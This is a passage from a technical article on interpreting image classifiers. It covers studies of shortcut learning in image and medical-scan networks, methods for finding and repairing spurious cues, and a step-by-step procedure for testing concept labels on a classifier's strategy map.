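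Ramaswamy and colleagues also propose a test for named concepts. If a network recognises bathrooms by their toilets and bathtubs, it should be at least as easy to detect toilets and bathtubs in its activations as to detect bathrooms. They found that many concepts were harder to detect than the classes they were supposed to explain, including all five that one explanation gave for "bathroom". This casts doubt on such explanations, though the comparison isn't quite fair. The researchers measured how well the scene network recognised bathrooms, which it had been trained to do, but looked for the objects in the activations of another network, trained on ImageNet. An analyst could run a fairer test by checking how well a linear classifier can detect jerseys in the activations of the classifier under study.

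### A 2026 attempt to find and repair shortcuts

More recent work suggests that unknown shortcuts are still hard to find. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained ResNet-18 networks on nine versions of five data sets. Most versions had a strong artificial link between the label and an irrelevant cue. In one, the task was to recognise smiling people. Every photograph had a watermark, which was bold in 98% of the photographs of smiling people and faint in 98% of the others.

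This network was right on 94% of the validation images, which contained the same link and so did not reveal the problem. On test images in which bold and faint watermarks were equally common in both classes, it was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing.

Delzer and Bender used SpRAy, which groups heatmaps, to sort the images by cue. They got usable results for only five of the nine versions. SpRAy worked almost perfectly for synthetic pictures in which the cue was the brightness of the background. In the smiling data, it put 30 non-smiling pictures into the group with bold watermarks, only six of which belonged there. When the cue was a person's gender, it found no usable groups.

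SpRAy sometimes grouped images by patterns other than the intended cue. In tissue images from two hospitals, the intended cue was a difference in colour, but SpRAy grouped some images by a black bar across the picture. In photographs of blond and non-blond people, it often grouped images by background instead of gender. These patterns could be additional shortcuts, so the groupings were not necessarily wrong. But Delzer and Bender needed many attempts even though they knew what they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge would have succeeded. UMAP also tended to split the main group into several smaller ones, which would look like extra strategies on a map.

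Some of the difficulty comes from the setup. In most versions, each rare group contained only ten images, and the watermark varied continuously in strength instead of being present or absent. A shortcut with more exceptions in the data should be easier to find.

The study also compared five ways of repairing the networks. The most consistently successful, CFKD, uses a generative model to search for a small, realistic edit to each photograph that makes the network change its answer. If the edit makes the person smile, the network responded to the mouth, but if it leaves the expression the same and makes the watermark bolder, the network responded to the watermark. CFKD adds the watermark edits to the training data with their correct labels and trains the network further.

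CFKD had the best average accuracy across the groups for six of the nine versions. For the smiling network, it raised this accuracy from 51% to 80%. It didn't help in one of the two versions of the hospital data. The edits also need a judge that can tell whether the true class has changed. Delzer and Bender used a network trained on balanced data for this instead of a human expert.

The edits are useful for checking a strategy map even without the repair. Because the search starts from the network's answer rather than the analyst's guess, it can find a cue that nobody has named. Suppose the map's label names jerseys as the cue for "basketball". If edits that turn "basketball" into "volleyball" regularly change the jerseys, that supports the label, but if they change the floor instead, the label should be rechecked.

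### Brain scans and other medical images

In medicine, it can be hard to say whether a cue is a shortcut. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, studied networks that distinguish brain scans of Alzheimer's patients from those of healthy people. Before training, researchers often use software to remove the skull and other surrounding tissue, which leaves a sharp artificial edge around the brain.

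Tinauer and colleagues used 990 scans from each group and trained the same type of network on eight versions of them. They removed the skull in half of the eight versions and converted some of the eight to pure black and white, which removes the grey shades that distinguish types of brain tissue. With the skull removed, accuracy was 81.6% for greyscale scans and 78.1 to 81.6% for black-and-white ones. With the skull in place, accuracy for greyscale scans was 71.1%. Heatmaps for the scans without the skull highlighted mainly the edge of the brain.

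The researchers conclude that the networks rely on the outline of the brain rather than the texture of its tissue, and they call this a shortcut. The evidence for the outline is good but indirect. They trained a new network for each version, so the black-and-white results show that a network can reach this accuracy without texture, but a network that had texture available may still have used it. A network can also do fairly well without the artificial edge, since one of the black-and-white versions with the skull in place reached 78.0%.

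The outline also contains medically relevant information, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain. A network that uses the outline may be measuring brain volume, as doctors do. But it may instead be responding to peculiarities of the software that drew the edge, which would be worrying. To test this, researchers could strip the same scans with different software and run the same trained network on them. If many diagnoses changed, the network would be relying on the processing.

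*Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* shows that accuracy can't settle such questions. The researchers, from the same group, used scans that reflect the amount of iron in the brain. One network, trained on stripped scans, reached 77.0% accuracy. Another, trained on complete scans with a penalty for heatmaps that highlighted areas outside the brain, reached 75.9%. Although their accuracy was similar, their heatmaps formed different groups. Only the second network's groups roughly matched the division between patients and healthy people, and its heatmaps highlighted the basal ganglia, where iron often builds up in Alzheimer's disease.

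Training directly rewarded heatmaps that stayed inside the brain, and a network can learn to produce such heatmaps without an equal change in what it relies on. The heatmaps' focus on the basal ganglia is more informative than their staying inside the brain, because the penalty covered the whole area outside the brain and didn't single out any structure within it.

Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, test a different link, the one between image regions and concepts. They alter regions of a retinal image and record how the strength of concepts such as "blood vessel" or "lesion" changes. They then fit a simpler model that predicts these changes from the altered regions. If the strength of "blood vessel" depends mainly on regions that contain vessels, the name is probably right.

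One study compared concepts from MedSAM, a network that outlines structures in medical images, with concepts from a model that handles both images and language. MedSAM's concepts matched the right locations better, and the simpler model explained 85% of the variation in their responses. But the other model's "blood vessel" concept responded more faithfully to changes in the vessels, and its concepts were more stable under some image defects.

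A test like this can catch a wrong name on a strategy map, but it can't show that the concept matters to a diagnosis, because it measures only the concept's response to the edits. An analyst also needs to record the classifier's response to the same edits.

### Testing a map's claim

The grass experiment is a good model for checking any group on a strategy map. With the jersey concept as the example, the procedure is:

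1. Write the claim as a prediction about images, and name a rival class. For example: "If the players wear plain T-shirts, the lead of 'basketball' over 'volleyball' will shrink." Decide beforehand how large a change would count.
2. Choose photographs that played no part in extracting or naming the concepts. Include some in which "jersey" ranks first and some in which it doesn't.
3. Replace the jerseys and leave everything else as it is. In a second copy of each photograph, make an equally large change to something that shouldn't matter, such as the spectators' clothes.
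4. For every version, record the coefficient of the jersey concept, the lead over the rival and the answer.
5. Repeat the edit with other likely cues, such as the ball and the hall, first one at a time and then together. This reveals cues that can replace each other.

At the penultimate layer, the analyst can also predict the size of the change. Suppose one unit of the jersey concept adds 1.2 to the lead, and the edit lowers its coefficient from 2 to 0.5. The lead should then fall by 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8. If it falls by only 0.6, changes in other concepts or the residual have offset the other 1.2.

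The four possible combinations of results point to different problems:

| Coefficient of "jersey" | Lead over volleyball | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| falls | falls | The name fits, and the network relies on jerseys in these photographs |
| falls | stays the same | The name fits, but other cues make up for the jerseys or the concept hardly affects the lead |
| stays the same | falls | The network uses jerseys, but through another concept or the residual |
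| stays the same | stays the same | The name is probably wrong, and there is no sign that the network relies on jerseys |

A control edit that changes the lead just as much would undermine the first and third explanations, because the network might be reacting to the editing itself.

Edited photographs keep everything else the same but can look artificial. New photographs look natural but differ in many ways at once, so it is worth using both. For the new ones, the analyst needs pictures with every combination of jersey and basketball, including the combinations that are rare in the training data. Suppose the network answers "basketball" for the following numbers of pictures out of 100 of each kind:

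| | With jerseys | Without jerseys |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 94 | 61 |
| Other sports | 35 | 2 |

The network would miss many more basketball games without jerseys and would often classify other sports as basketball when the players wear them. With 100 pictures of each kind, each percentage is uncertain by up to about ten points, so differences this large are unlikely to be chance. The jerseys may still not be the cause, because games without them often take place on driveways and in parks, and the errors may come from the absence of an indoor court. If swapping the jerseys for T-shirts in indoor photographs barely changes the lead, while replacing the hall with a driveway reduces it sharply, "indoor court" is a better name for the group than "jersey".
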